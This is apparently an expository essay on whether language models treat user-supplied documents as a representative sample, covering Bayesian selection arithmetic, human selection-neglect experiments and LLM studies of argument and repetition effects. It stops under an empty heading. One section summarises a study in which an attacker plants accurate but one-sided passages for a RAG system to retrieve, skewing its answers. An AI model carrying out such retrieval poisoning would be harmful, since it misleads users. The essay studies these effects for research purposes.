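# Do language models treat user-supplied documents as a representative sample of evidence?

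## When a set of documents can stand for all the evidence

A large language model learns from a very large body of text and then produces text in reply to questions. It can draw on its context, which is the text it receives when asked, including any documents supplied, and on its prior knowledge (also called "parametric knowledge"), which is what it learned in training and can state without documents. Much everyday use relies on the context. People paste in papers or reports and ask what follows from them, or they use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection and gives the model the documents it finds before the model answers.

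A person or a search program chose the documents that a user gives a model. Suppose a user supplies five papers, all of which report that a certain treatment works, and asks whether it does. The five may be all the research there is, a random sample from a literature that mostly agrees, or the favourable ones among twenty that the user had downloaded. Every paper can be honest and accurate in all three cases. The cases differ in the selection process, the rule or habit that determined which documents reached the model, and the text of a paper rarely gives any clue to it.

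A set of documents is a representative sample if how it was chosen does not depend on what the documents conclude. Evidence is one-sided if the documents all favour one conclusion, though each may be accurate. A set can be both, since a random handful from a one-sided literature will be one-sided too. Selection neglect is the mistake of drawing conclusions from a selected set as if it were a representative sample. A reader can make this mistake even if they understand every document correctly.

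Deference is how far a model's answer moves from its prior answer towards what the documents say. A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between the context and the model's prior knowledge, or between documents in the context. An answer has context faithfulness if it follows the supplied documents and they support it. "The treatment works" is faithful to the five papers however the user got them, so a high faithfulness score does not indicate how the papers were selected.

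### The same five papers under different rules

Bayes' rule gives the odds on a hypothesis after some evidence: take the odds before, and multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here the evidence has two parts. Five studies came out positive, and those five reached the model. Both belong in the likelihood:

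odds after = odds before × P(model receives D | treatment works) ÷ P(model receives D | treatment does not work)

D stands for the supplied set. Each of the two probabilities is a sum over all the ways the whole literature might have turned out:

P(model receives D | H) = sum over E of P(E | H) × P(user supplies D | E)

H is one of the two hypotheses, E is a complete set of results that includes D, and the last factor is the selection process. Statisticians also include a term for selection when they analyze surveys and medical cohorts. *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Arruda, Chervet and colleagues, 2026) gives the target of inference as p(θ | Y, S = 1; C), the distribution of an unknown quantity θ given the outcomes Y, the background characteristics C, and the fact that these cases entered the dataset (S = 1). Selection neglect means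 leaving out the condition S = 1.

Suppose there are twenty studies, each of which independently comes out positive with probability 0.6 if the treatment works and 0.2 if it does not. The model's prior probability that the treatment works is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4.

Suppose the user drew five of the twenty at random and all five were positive. The probability of that is 0.6⁵ = 0.07776 if the treatment works and 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 if it does not. The ratio is 243, which raises the odds that the treatment works to 243 to 4, or a probability of about 98%.

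A user who wants to make a case might instead show the model five positive studies whenever the twenty include at least five. If the treatment works, the twenty are nearly certain to include that many (probability 0.9997). If it does not, the probabilities of zero, one, two, three and four positives are 0.012, 0.058, 0.137, 0.205 and 0.218, which sum to 0.630, so the probability of five or more is 0.370. The likelihood ratio is 0.9997 ÷ 0.370, or about 2.7. Odds of 1 to 4 become 2.7 to 4, which gives a probability of about 40% that the treatment works.

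The probability falls further if the user supplies every positive study and the model knows this and knows that there are twenty studies in total. The other fifteen must then be negative. A negative result is half as likely if the treatment works as if it doesn't (0.4 against 0.8), so the likelihood ratio is 243 ÷ 2¹⁵, or about 0.007. The probability that the treatment works drops to roughly 0.2%, even though the five papers are the same.

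The number of studies the user had to choose from matters a great deal. The figures below are for a user who shows five positive studies whenever five exist.

| Studies in existence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the treatment works |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 | 98% |
| 10 | 25 | 86% |
| 20 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 50 | 1.02 | 20% |

With fifty studies to pick from, almost anyone can find five positive ones for almost any claim, so those five give the model no reason to change its estimate. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result. If a sender with a stake in the receiver's conclusion picks the K most favourable items out of N, what the receiver can learn shrinks to nothing as N grows and K stays fixed.

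A model will rarely know which kind of user it has, so it should average over the possibilities. For example, it might assign a 99% chance that the user drew at random and a 1% chance that the user picked positives in the way just described. The probability of receiving five positives is then 0.99 × 0.07776 + 0.01 × 0.9997 = 0.0870 if the treatment works, and 0.99 × 0.00032 + 0.01 × 0.370 = 0.0040 if it does not. The 1% suspicion lowers the ratio of these two probabilities from 243 to about 22, and the probability that the treatment works from 98% to 84%. With a 10% suspicion, the ratio is about 4.6 and the probability that the treatment works is 53%.

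A small suspicion that the user picked positive papers has a large effect because five random papers on a useless treatment would all be positive only about once in 3,000 tries, whereas a user who picks positives will produce five more than a third of the time. Seeing five positives out of five should also increase the suspicion. By the same arithmetic, a model that began with a 1% suspicion of picking should end with one of about 24%. The exact figures apply only to this toy case, but the same imbalance will appear wherever a random sample would rarely be all positive and a selected one usually would be.

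### When selection can be ignored

The selection process drops out of the calculation when the chance that the user supplies D is the same for every possible literature E that contains D. That chance is then a constant factor in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and leaves only the ordinary likelihood of the five results. A random draw meets this condition, because any given five of the twenty studies have a 1 in 15,504 chance of being drawn, whatever the other fifteen found. The condition fails when the user picks only positive results, because the chance of supplying D then depends on how many of the twenty are positive. If only five are, the user is certain to supply those five. If twelve are, a user choosing five of them at random has a 1 in 792 chance of supplying D.

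The ratio therefore depends on whether the studies left out affected which ones were sent. Suppose a user draws five studies at random, once, and sends them only if all five are positive. The ratio is still 243, even though this user has a motive and a filter, because nothing in the other fifteen studies affected what was sent. If the user instead keeps redrawing until five positives come up, the ratio is back to 2.7.

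A model can ignore how documents were selected if the user has supplied all the relevant ones, or chose them by a feature unrelated to the results, such as year of publication or language. But a link to the results is easy to miss. Arruda and colleagues describe an infection survey in which women are less likely to take part and more likely to be infected. The survey underestimates how common the infection is, even though nobody picked participants by their test result.

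Some questions can also be answered from an unrepresentative set of documents. If the user asks whether any trial has ever reported liver damage, one sound paper reporting it is enough to answer yes, however hard the user had to look for it.

Where selection matters, correcting for it requires a model of the selection process. One classical method, inverse-probability weighting, weights each case by the inverse of its probability of being included. It cannot correct for documents that had no chance of being included. Arruda and colleagues instead simulate the selection together with the data and train a neural network on the results, but they too must specify the selection rule. They also warn that the usual checks of a fitted model against its data cannot reveal a bias that selection introduced. Collecting more documents under the same rule reduces random error but does not remove the bias.

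### What people do with selected evidence

It would be unfair to hold language models to a standard that careful people never meet, and economists have measured how well people judge selected evidence. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) had a computer draw six numbers from the set 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and paid participants at the University of Bonn for estimating their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computerised source then showed more of the numbers. If the participant had guessed "high", it showed every remaining number above 100, adding random low ones to reach three if there were too few. It did the reverse after a guess of "low". Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

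Correcting for the hidden numbers is easy. After a "high" guess, each hidden number must be 50, 70 or 90, so it counts as 70 on average. In one task, participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, with two numbers hidden. The four visible numbers average 130, and the best estimate of the average of all six is 110. The 74 participants in this condition gave a mean answer of about 119. A control group of 38 saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each hidden one, which gave them the same information, and their mean answer was just under 110.

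Enke places each answer on a scale from 0 (full correction) to 1 (averaging the numbers on the screen). Across eight tasks, the group that saw selected numbers scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group. Only about half of that group followed a stable rule from task to task, but 87% of those who did either corrected fully or did not correct at all, so the middling figure does not describe most of them. Completing six earlier tasks with feedback on the results made no difference.

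Lack of skill explains little of why so many people fail at this simple sum, because almost 80% gave the right figure when asked directly for the average of numbers known to lie above, or below, 100. People also ignored the hidden numbers in a variant where the visible ones were a random subset, so there was no selection to correct for. A one-line hint on the screen to pay attention to the draws that the source did not show cut the median score from 0.5 to 0.1 and the mean from 0.5 to 0.3. Enke concludes that for many participants the hidden numbers never came to mind. Some people probably do struggle with the logic, though, since the hint did not help everyone.

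Enke's participants knew the selection rule, but users of language models seldom state theirs. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, varied how much participants knew about the rule. Each participant faced a virtual urn of 100 balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red, with each number equally likely. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls, showed every red one, and showed each blue one with a probability of 10%. Participants then guessed the number of red balls in the urn and said how sure they were. One group of 62 knew the whole procedure. A second group knew that they were seeing only some of the five draws, but not which color was missing. A third group was told nothing about hidden draws.

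| What participants knew | Share of guesses at 60 reds | Mean guess, all rounds | Mean guess, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full rule | 31.3% | 38.2 | 36.6 |
| That some draws were hidden | 53.1% | 46.0 | 51.0 |
| Nothing about hidden draws | 56.6% | 48.0 | 49.8 |

An unbiased group would guess 60 about a third of the time, and the people who knew the rule did. Warning the second group that draws were missing helped very little. It did hardly better than the third group, and both became less accurate over the rounds. Many people saw samples that were almost all red, even though they knew that no urn held more than 60 red balls. Confidence rose in all three groups and was about the same in each. The number of semesters of university statistics people had taken had no systematic effect.

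The two uninformed groups can be partly defended. López-Pérez and colleagues show that when the urn holds few reds, a perfectly Bayesian participant who starts out unsure whether draws are hidden can become steadily more convinced that no draws are hidden, because the small samples from such an urn fit that belief well. This defence does not cover participants whose urns held 60 reds, and they did no better.

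Participants who knew the rule showed no bias in the urn experiment, but in Enke's experiment about half the bias remained. López-Pérez and colleagues suspect that the arithmetic explains the difference, since their urn task required only a division, while Enke's required an average over hidden values. Enke's data fit this explanation, as neglect increased when he made the visible numbers harder to average but left the hidden ones just as easy to infer.

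In the experiment closest to the five-of-twenty example, a second person selects the evidence. Farina and colleagues paired 414 students at Columbia and New York University as senders and receivers. The sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow and saw N balls drawn from it, each marked with a letter from A to D. A was the most likely letter in a red urn, and D in a yellow one. The sender could show the receiver up to K of the balls, and earned more the more strongly the receiver believed the urn was red. Both sides knew N and K. Receivers who saw a single A put the chance of red at 82% on average when it was the only ball drawn, and at 64% when the sender had fifty to choose from. They allowed for selection, but not enough. In three of four comparisons they made about two-thirds of the adjustment that would have served them best, and in the fourth about four-fifths.

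### Reading silence as bad news

In the theory of disclosure games, where an informed sender can withhold evidence but cannot fake it, a reader who distrusts the sender can do much more than discount the evidence somewhat. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested the theory in nearly its simplest form. The sender learns a whole number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it or stays silent. The receiver earns more for a guess closer to the truth, and the sender earns more the higher the guess.

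A sender with a 5 will reveal it, because staying silent can only leave them worse off. Silence then means a 4 at most, so a sender with a 4 does better to reveal it too. Senders with a 3 and then a 2 reveal theirs for the same reason, which leaves only the sender with a 1. A sceptical receiver should therefore assume that a silent sender has a 1, and this scepticism forces everyone else to reveal their numbers. Economists call this unravelling.

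In a laboratory experiment by Jin and colleagues with 324 participants, senders disclosed less than predicted. About 95% of senders with a 4 or a 5 revealed their number, but most senders with a 2 kept quiet. Silence was the better choice for them because receivers guessed too high when no number was revealed. Participants reached the predicted outcome only when they learned the true number after every round and also took turns in both roles.

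If the model applied this argument to the five papers, it would treat every missing study as negative, which is the harsh case above with its 0.2%. Doing this routinely would be a mistake. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, reviews the work on where unravelling breaks down. A common theme is that it fails when the receiver does not know how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove there is no more. His example is a hedge fund that shows investors its recent returns. However long the record, a worse stretch may have come before it, so some suspicion always remains, yet investors cannot assume the worst of every fund. A user with five papers is in much the same position, because those may be the only five the user found, and the user cannot prove it.

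The argument also fails when space is limited. If the user can attach only five files, we should expect the other fifteen to be missing, and the ratio of 2.7 is the right one. A reader who expects selection can then sometimes learn more from a picked set than from an unpicked one. For a sender who may show three balls, Farina and colleagues calculate that the correlation between the truth and a rational receiver's estimate should rise from 0.70 when only three balls exist to 0.85 when ten do, then fall to 0.24 at fifty. If a sender has ten balls to choose from and still shows a poor set, the receiver learns a lot. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, find a related effect in tests of a simple hypothesis, where selection that the evaluator anticipates can make the data more informative if the noise has the right shape, as normal noise does. In the running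 example, suppose a user known to put forward the five best of twenty papers includes a negative one. Fewer than five positive papers must then exist, which is about 2,000 times more likely if the treatment does not work.

Not everyone with a stake in the answer selects evidence to favor it. A minority of the senders in Farina and colleagues' experiment, 17% in one condition with fifty balls, showed their best evidence when the urn was red but held it back when the urn was yellow, and they earned less as a result. A model that treated every user as trying to mislead it would misjudge these people, along with the larger number who have no stake in the answer.

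### Flagging, discounting and seeking

A model that takes into account how the documents were selected can show it in three ways. It can flag the problem by saying, without being asked, that the documents may not represent all the evidence. It can discount the documents, so that its answer defers to them less. Or it can seek what is missing by asking the user how the papers were chosen or by running its own search.

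A model can easily mention possible selection without adjusting for it, or the reverse. One model may add a sentence about selection and still conclude that the treatment almost certainly works, so the caveat changes nothing. Another may put the probability at 40% without mentioning that it suspects selection. That figure is right if the user picked positive results but badly wrong if the user drew the documents at random, and a user who drew at random can't correct the mistake without knowing about the suspicion.

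Asking for more information tends to be the most useful option when the model can do it. With a 1% suspicion, the model in the example assigned a probability of 84%, and an honest answer to "how did you choose these?" would change that to 98% or 40%. The model can test even a user who is plainly arguing a case. Suppose it has reached 40%, knows that twenty studies exist, and asks for five more positive ones. The probability rises to about 99% if the user can produce them, because at least ten of the twenty are then positive, and falls to about 8% if the user cannot.

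The experiments on people measured almost only discounting, because the participants typed in a number and had nobody to question. The closest measure of flagging was the confidence rating in the urn experiment, where the group that knew draws were missing was as confident as the group that knew the full rule. López-Pérez and colleagues remark that people with so little doubt are unlikely to pay for information about how their sample came about.

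Tests of how models handle missing evidence also differ in which responses they allow or discourage. A forced choice between two answers can detect only discounting. An instruction to use only the supplied documents rules out most discounting and discourages the model from flagging that evidence may be missing. A model with no search tool and only one turn can ask the user about missing evidence, but it can't use the answer.

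## The view that models take supplied documents at face value

One view is that language models treat the documents they are given as the whole literature, even when a user supplies only five favourable papers. On this view, models do not point out that the documents were selected, give them less weight for that reason, or look for what is missing.

*Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter, 2024) offers the most developed theory behind this view. It takes the term "metacognitive myopia" from the psychologist Klaus Fiedler, who applied it to human judgement. In Fiedler's account, people use the information in front of them quite accurately, even when there is a lot of it, but hardly consider where it came from or whether it is valid. He attributes this to a lack of monitoring and control rather than to laziness or limited capacity. Monitoring means checking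 whether information and reasoning deserve trust, and control means correcting the answer when they do not.

Scholten and colleagues apply this to models. A model that accurately processes a skewed sample will give a skewed answer, so the fault is that it has no mechanism to recognise and correct the skew. They list five symptoms: models fail to ignore invalid sources, give weight to mere repetition, neglect base rates, favour whatever they have more information about, and confuse levels of aggregation. An example of the last is a trend that holds within every group but reverses when the groups are pooled. Scholten and colleagues regard the first three symptoms as well documented and the last two as predictions that still need testing.

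Their example of base-rate neglect shows that a user can select evidence without meaning to. Suppose people have written twice as much about the governing party as about the opposition, with the same mix of praise and criticism for each. If a voter asks a model for each party's advantages, the answer will favour the government, because there is more praise of it to draw on. If the voter asks for disadvantages, the answer will favour the opposition. Each answer may be a fair summary of the material relevant to the question.

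This is a theory illustrated with hypothetical examples, and much of it concerns training data rather than user-supplied documents. The claim that models lack monitoring is too strong if it means that they have none. Scholten and colleagues themselves describe earlier work in which a model learned to predict whether it could answer a question correctly, doing well on familiar kinds of task and poorly on new ones. That is a form of monitoring, though of the model's prior knowledge rather than the origin of a sample. For supplied documents, the theory predicts that answers will follow the balance and amount of material in the context, however it got there.

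### Moving a model's stance with arguments

In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) measured how far supplied arguments move models on disputed questions. They took 107 debates from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica website that sets out both sides of American controversies, from gun control to whether golf is a sport. The site provided 517 arguments in favour and 498 against, all written by people who were not trying to influence a model. Each model answered neutrally worded questions under four conditions: no arguments, arguments from one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, and equal numbers from both.

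Triedman and Shmatikov tested five models on all 107 issues: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Opus 4, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B. To save money, they ran GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini on only ten issues, choosing ones on which the first five models disagreed strongly. They worded each question in six ways and ran each wording 15 times, giving 90 answers for each arrangement of arguments.

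Models often favoured one side consistently before they were given any arguments, with at least 95% of answers on one side in 222 of the 575 model-issue pairs. Adding arguments generally shifted the answers, roughly in proportion to the share of arguments on each side. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, split evenly on whether to take down historic statues when it was given no arguments. It favoured removal every time when given only arguments for removal, and opposed it in 97.2% of answers when given only arguments against. With three arguments for removal and one against, it favoured removal in 93.3% of answers. With one for and three against, it opposed removal in 59.4%.

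A single argument could undo the effect of a one-sided set. Llama 3.1 405B opposed the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, in 100% of its answers when it saw only arguments against the law. When the set included one argument for it, opposition fell to 6.7%. For eight of the nine models, one contrary argument moved answers on some issues by more than 50 percentage points.

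To compare models, Triedman and Shmatikov calculate an "open-mindedness" score for each issue:

score = 100 × sum of (weight × change in share × flip) ÷ 9

The change in share is the absolute difference between the proportion of "pro" answers with arguments and the proportion without them. The flip term is 1 if the model's most common answer switches sides and 0 otherwise, so a change without a switch adds nothing to the sum. The weight is 3 for balanced arguments, 2 for three against one and 1 for a one-sided set. If a model goes from 67% "pro" to 14% when three of four arguments are "con", the change of 0.53 is multiplied by 2 and adds 1.06 to the sum, or about 12 points to the score for that issue.

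Claude Opus 4 had the highest average on the full set of issues, at 7.14, and Llama 3.1 405B the lowest, at 5.19. On the ten disputed issues, Grok 3 led with 10.58, 39% above the median. These scores look low partly because even a model that always sided with the majority of the arguments it was given would score far below 100. If such a model started at 100% "pro", it would switch sides only when most of the arguments were "con". It would get 3 of the 9 points, a score of 33, assuming that balanced arguments didn't change its position. If it started almost evenly split, it would score about 17. Scores of 5 to 7 therefore suggest that models often kept their initial position.

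The score's written definition is also a problem. It compares the share of the most common answer before and after, so taken literally, it would count a complete reversal from 100% "pro" to 100% "con" as no change. The worked example of 67% and 14% follows the more sensible reading, but the raw percentages are a safer guide to what the models did.

Some answers moved against the arguments. Llama 3.1 8B became 12.2 percentage points more favourable to a TikTok ban after reading only arguments against one. There were 26 such reversals for Claude Opus 4, 13 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 4 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Most were very small; Haiku's averaged 1.1%, or one answer in 90. Each model was given more than 200 one-sided sets of arguments, so even the TikTok result could be due to chance. Opus 4's reversals mostly arose because it often refused to take a side when it had no arguments.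 Once it stopped refusing, the shares of both positions could rise.

### What a forced choice can show

Triedman and Shmatikov's questions included instructions such as "You must choose A or B" and "No neutral responses allowed", and a program then searched each reply for the chosen letter. A model that detected a lopsided selection of documents still had to choose a side, and the results would not have recorded any warning it added. MillStone therefore measures changes in a model's answers but cannot show whether the model would have flagged the selection. Triedman and Shmatikov imposed this restriction deliberately, to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the wording, and they take no position on how open-minded a model should be.

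Moving towards the evidence is also rational. Even the five hand-picked papers in the running example should raise the probability that the treatment works from 20% to 40%. Such a move can be wrong only in its size, and MillStone has no standard for judging size because its issues are matters of opinion. For example, nobody can say how far four good arguments against the death penalty should shift someone's view.

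A forced choice can also exaggerate how far a model's preference has shifted. A model that only slightly favors one answer may give it nearly every time. If a few sentences then make it slightly favor the other answer, it may give that one nearly every time instead.

These objections only partly weaken the Affordable Care Act result. The drop from 100% to 6.7% may overstate the change in the model's leaning. But the argument that caused it came from a public website that collects well-known arguments, and it had very probably appeared many times in Llama 3.1 405B's training data. If the model had been drawing on that knowledge when it saw only hostile arguments, adding one familiar argument on the other side should have made little difference. Its answer seems to have depended on whether the argument was in the context, as the face-value view predicts. Alternatively, the model may have taken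 an entirely hostile set of arguments as a sign of the answer the user wanted.

Claude Opus 4's refusals are better evidence, because they show that a model could decline to answer even in this format. Without arguments, Opus 4 refused in 83.3% of its replies on gun control, 76.7% on American socialism and 74.4% on reparations for slavery, and it refused more than 30% of the time on 19 issues. The refusals disappeared when Triedman and Shmatikov added arguments, even balanced ones that give no obvious reason to prefer either side. The strength of the evidence therefore does not explain well why the model became willing to choose.

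Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that Anthropic trained Opus 4 not to state political views. If so, the documents may have made the question look like a request to judge arguments rather than reveal an opinion. The result shows that supplying documents can remove the model's caution, and that a one-sided set removed it as readily as a balanced one. But declining to give a political opinion is different from flagging one-sided evidence, so the result does not show that Opus 4 failed to notice that the documents had been selected to favor one side.

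### Repetition, order and number

A better test of the face-value view needs a case where we know how much the model's answer should change, such as repetition. If a model has already read a passage, a rewording of it is just as likely to exist whether the claim is true or false. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the answer should not change. Scholten and colleagues predict that it will, and compare this to Wittgenstein's example of a man who checks a newspaper story by buying more copies of the same paper.

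The method for testing this grew out of an older experiment in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), which gave models two web passages with opposite answers to a yes-or-no question and counted how often they chose each passage's answer. Models chose a passage's answer more often when it had a line at the top stating that the text was about the question. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral did not help, and sometimes hurt. The models tested, which included LLaMA-2 and GPT-4, are now outdated. Wan and colleagues also told the models to use only the supplied text, which left them little room to discount it.

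*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested groups of passages instead of pairs. Its dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions and 15,058 web passages, about nine per question, split almost evenly between the two answers. In the main experiment, each model first answered without documents and then received up to ten passages that all opposed its answer. Depending on the condition, the passages came from different web pages or were machine-written rewordings of a single passage.

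| Model | Answers flipped by different passages | Answers flipped by rewordings | Average number needed: different passages | Average number needed: rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

In all four models, rewordings of one passage flipped more answers than different passages did, but only after more repetitions. With only one or two passages, Llama 3.1 70B responded more to different passages, and rewordings came to have the larger effect as the number grew. Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a statement as truer after hearing it again.

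The claim that repetition beats variety is weaker than it looks in the table. Naphade averaged over 200 questions, so a gap of six or seven points in one model could be chance, though chance is less likely to produce a gap in the same direction in all four. The dataset also has fewer than five passages per side on average, so many questions may have run out of different passages well before ten, while a machine can reword a passage as often as needed.

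The weaker claim, that copies have some effect, is better supported. The averages in the last column are well above 1, so in many cases the first version of the passage failed to flip the answer and a later version succeeded. Naphade removed web addresses and dates, so a model may have treated the rewordings as separate pages by writers who agreed with each other. Even so, a careful reader who sees the same argument ten times in slightly different words should suspect a common origin.

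The order of the passages mattered less. With one passage on each side, Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer if the passage supporting that answer came first. Asking models to reason step by step changed their probabilities by less than half a percentage point on average.

Naphade also reports that larger models' probabilities shift less, but his numbers are hard to reconcile. His fitted curve gives an average shift of 0.18 for a model with one billion parameters and about 0.12 for one with 70 billion. Yet he reports a shift of only 0.0074 for Llama 3.1 70B, even though the full set of passages flipped 12.1% of its answers. The 0.0074 is close to the change in the model's average probability of "yes", from 68.1% to 68.8%, where increases and decreases cancel out. The prompt that asked for probabilities also told models to rely only on the information provided, which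 again discouraged them from discounting the passages.

Repetition had less effect when the context contained an open disagreement. If the model started with one passage on each side, further passages changed fewer answers, and for Llama 3.1 70B the effect of rewordings declined faster than that of different passages. In smaller models, rewordings sometimes still had more effect. When Naphade asked directly, models recognised a conflict between passages about 90% of the time, but five supplied papers that all agree contain no such conflict. Models were also worse at identifying which answer each passage supported when the set was heavily one-sided.

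### More evidence about one option

A user can also skew an answer by supplying more material about one option than another. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, tested this with a task adapted from psychology. Participants read 39 statements about the behaviour of two groups of animals and chose which group a new teammate should come from. The larger group had 18 good statements and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 good and 4 bad, so 69% of the statements about each group were good.

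Of 99 people, 46% chose the smaller group. Nine models, each answering 100 times, chose it 15% of the time on average. GPT-5.2, from December 2025 and the newest model in any of these experiments, chose it 12% of the time. Results were weaker and more mixed in a similar task about buying shares in one of two companies, where 40% of people chose the company with less coverage. The models chose that company 31% of the time on average, with GPT-5.2 at 43% and GPT-5 at 9%.

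A preference for the larger group is defensible, although Mai and colleagues treat an even split as the correct result. A reader who starts with no idea how either group behaves should estimate the rate of good behaviour by adding one good and one bad statement to each group's count. That gives 19 out of 28, or 67.9%, for the larger group and 10 out of 15, or 66.7%, for the smaller. The difference is trivial, but someone who has to pick one group can reasonably choose the larger one every time.

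A follow-up with four of the models removes most of this defence. Mai and colleagues cut the larger group's statements to 16 good and 8 bad, so that the smaller group had a slightly better record. The same calculation now favours the smaller group, by 66.7% to 65.4%. GPT-5.2 still chose the smaller group only 31% of the time, and GPT-4o only 22%. Across the animal and company tasks, seven of the eight rates of choosing the smaller group were significantly below half. The margin is small, and a reader with a stronger initial belief that both groups are about average could still prefer the larger one. But the models were able to use proportions when the amounts were equal: with 13 statements about each group of animals and a clear difference in quality, all four picked the better group more than half the time.

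A detailed reminder helped some models more than others. Mai and colleagues told three small open models that only proportions matter and listed the steps for calculating them. The share of answers choosing the smaller group of animals rose from 28% to 50% in a DeepSeek model, but only from 17% to 25% in a Llama model and from 11% to 24% in a Gemma model. By comparison, Enke's one-line hint removed most of the median participant's bias.

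Models also rated events that appeared together as more likely to be connected than people did. In one scenario, a boss and a coworker suddenly exchange many emails, and the next day the boss turns the reader down for promotion. Participants rated how likely the events in this and a second scenario were to be connected, on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 meaning "uncertain". People averaged 4.34 and models 5.37. The timing is some evidence of a connection, so a rating above 4 is not in itself an error. The models also lowered their ratings when the scenarios were changed to rule out a connection, for example by putting the promotion decision before the emails. The four models tested then gave average ratings of about 2.6. But the person telling such a story chooses which events to include, and models appear to allow for that even less than people do.

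These tasks share MillStone's limits. The instructions for the animal task said that no further information was available, and Mai and colleagues discarded the very few replies that made no choice. The results help show how models weigh unequal amounts of evidence, but not whether a model would, if free to, ask why it had received twice as much about one group.

### When models write full answers

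In *Epistemic Bias Injection*, Wu and Saxena (2025) let models answer in their own words. They studied an attacker who publishes passages that are accurate but all favour one side, in the hope that a RAG system will retrieve them. In their main test, they used 452 controversial questions and a collection of Wikipedia pages, and gave the model five retrieved passages per question.

To measure stance, Wu and Saxena turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They found the direction along which passages with different views on the same question varied most, and scored each text by its position in that direction. On a sample of 350 passages, the ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with GPT-5.2's ratings of how strongly each passage supported or opposed the position in question.

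When the retrieved passages shifted towards one side, so did the answers from Llama 3 8B, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and GPT-4.1, even though the prompt told the models to think critically about the passages. Checking the passages for factual errors would not have helped much, because an automated fact-checker found support for 73% to 79% of the sentences it could verify in the planted passages, compared with 63% in the ordinary ones.

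The forced-choice objection does not apply here, since the models could have written that all their sources leaned one way. But Wu and Saxena scored the stance of each answer as a single number, which may not show whether the models did so. An answer that repeats a one-sided case and then warns the reader about it could score much the same as one that gives no warning.

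## The view that models weigh documents against what they already know

The rival view is that a model compares a document with its prior knowledge before accepting it. If the model is sure of its own answer, or the document's claim is implausible, it keeps its answer. If it is unsure and the claim is plausible, it accepts the claim, as a sensible reader would. On this view, arguments moved models so easily in MillStone because its debates are matters of opinion, where models have little firm knowledge. Five favourable papers on a treatment should sway a model much less if it already knows the results of other trials.

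Most of the evidence comes from experiments on knowledge conflicts, which share a simple method. The experimenter asks a model a question without documents and records its answer, then supplies a document that contradicts the answer, asks again, and counts how often each answer wins. A common summary is the memorization ratio, which Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, define as:

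M = p(original) ÷ (p(original) + p(substitute))

Here p(original) is the share of questions on which the model keeps the original answer, and p(substitute) is the share on which it gives the document's answer. The ratio leaves out replies that match neither. It ranges from 0 for a model that always follows the document to 1 for a model that never does. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* that the ratio is hard to interpret if the model may not have known the answer beforehand. A low score then doesn't necessarily mean that the document overrode prior knowledge.

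### Why the early results disagree

Longpre and colleagues took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name of the same type. Models often gave the original name anyway. Jeripity Venkata (2026) reports in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that this happened about 47% of the time across seven models.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* that swapping names made the documents too easy to reject. A sentence in one of their own name-swapped passages describes London as the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C.", which fits the rest of the sentence.

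Xie and colleagues therefore asked ChatGPT to write false passages from scratch. For example, if a model answered that Demis Hassabis was the chief scientist of Google DeepMind, ChatGPT would write a paragraph saying that Jeff Dean was. They kept a question only if the false passage clearly supported the false answer, and if the model repeated its own answer after reading a passage it had written to support that answer. The second check removed answers that the model did not hold firmly. By Jeripity Venkata's count, models followed these fluent false passages about 96% of the time when they had no other evidence. The models could choose their own answer, the passage's answer or "uncertain", but the instructions told them to answer from the evidence supplied.

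The same models that tended to keep their own answers when passages had swapped names adopted the passages' answers when the text was fluent, so document quality explains much of the disagreement. The gap seems to have narrowed since. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, assigned a higher probability to the passage's answer than to its own on 88% of questions with swapped names and 98% with fluent passages.

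Models also held on to their answers more when they were given several documents and at least one supported the answer. When Xie and colleagues supplied one passage that supported the model's answer and one that contradicted it, models tended to keep their answer. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, found something similar in systems that read many passages at once. When they altered every passage, only 2% to 15% of answers still came from memory, but when they altered only some, the systems leaned towards the original answer.

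### Confidence and plausibility

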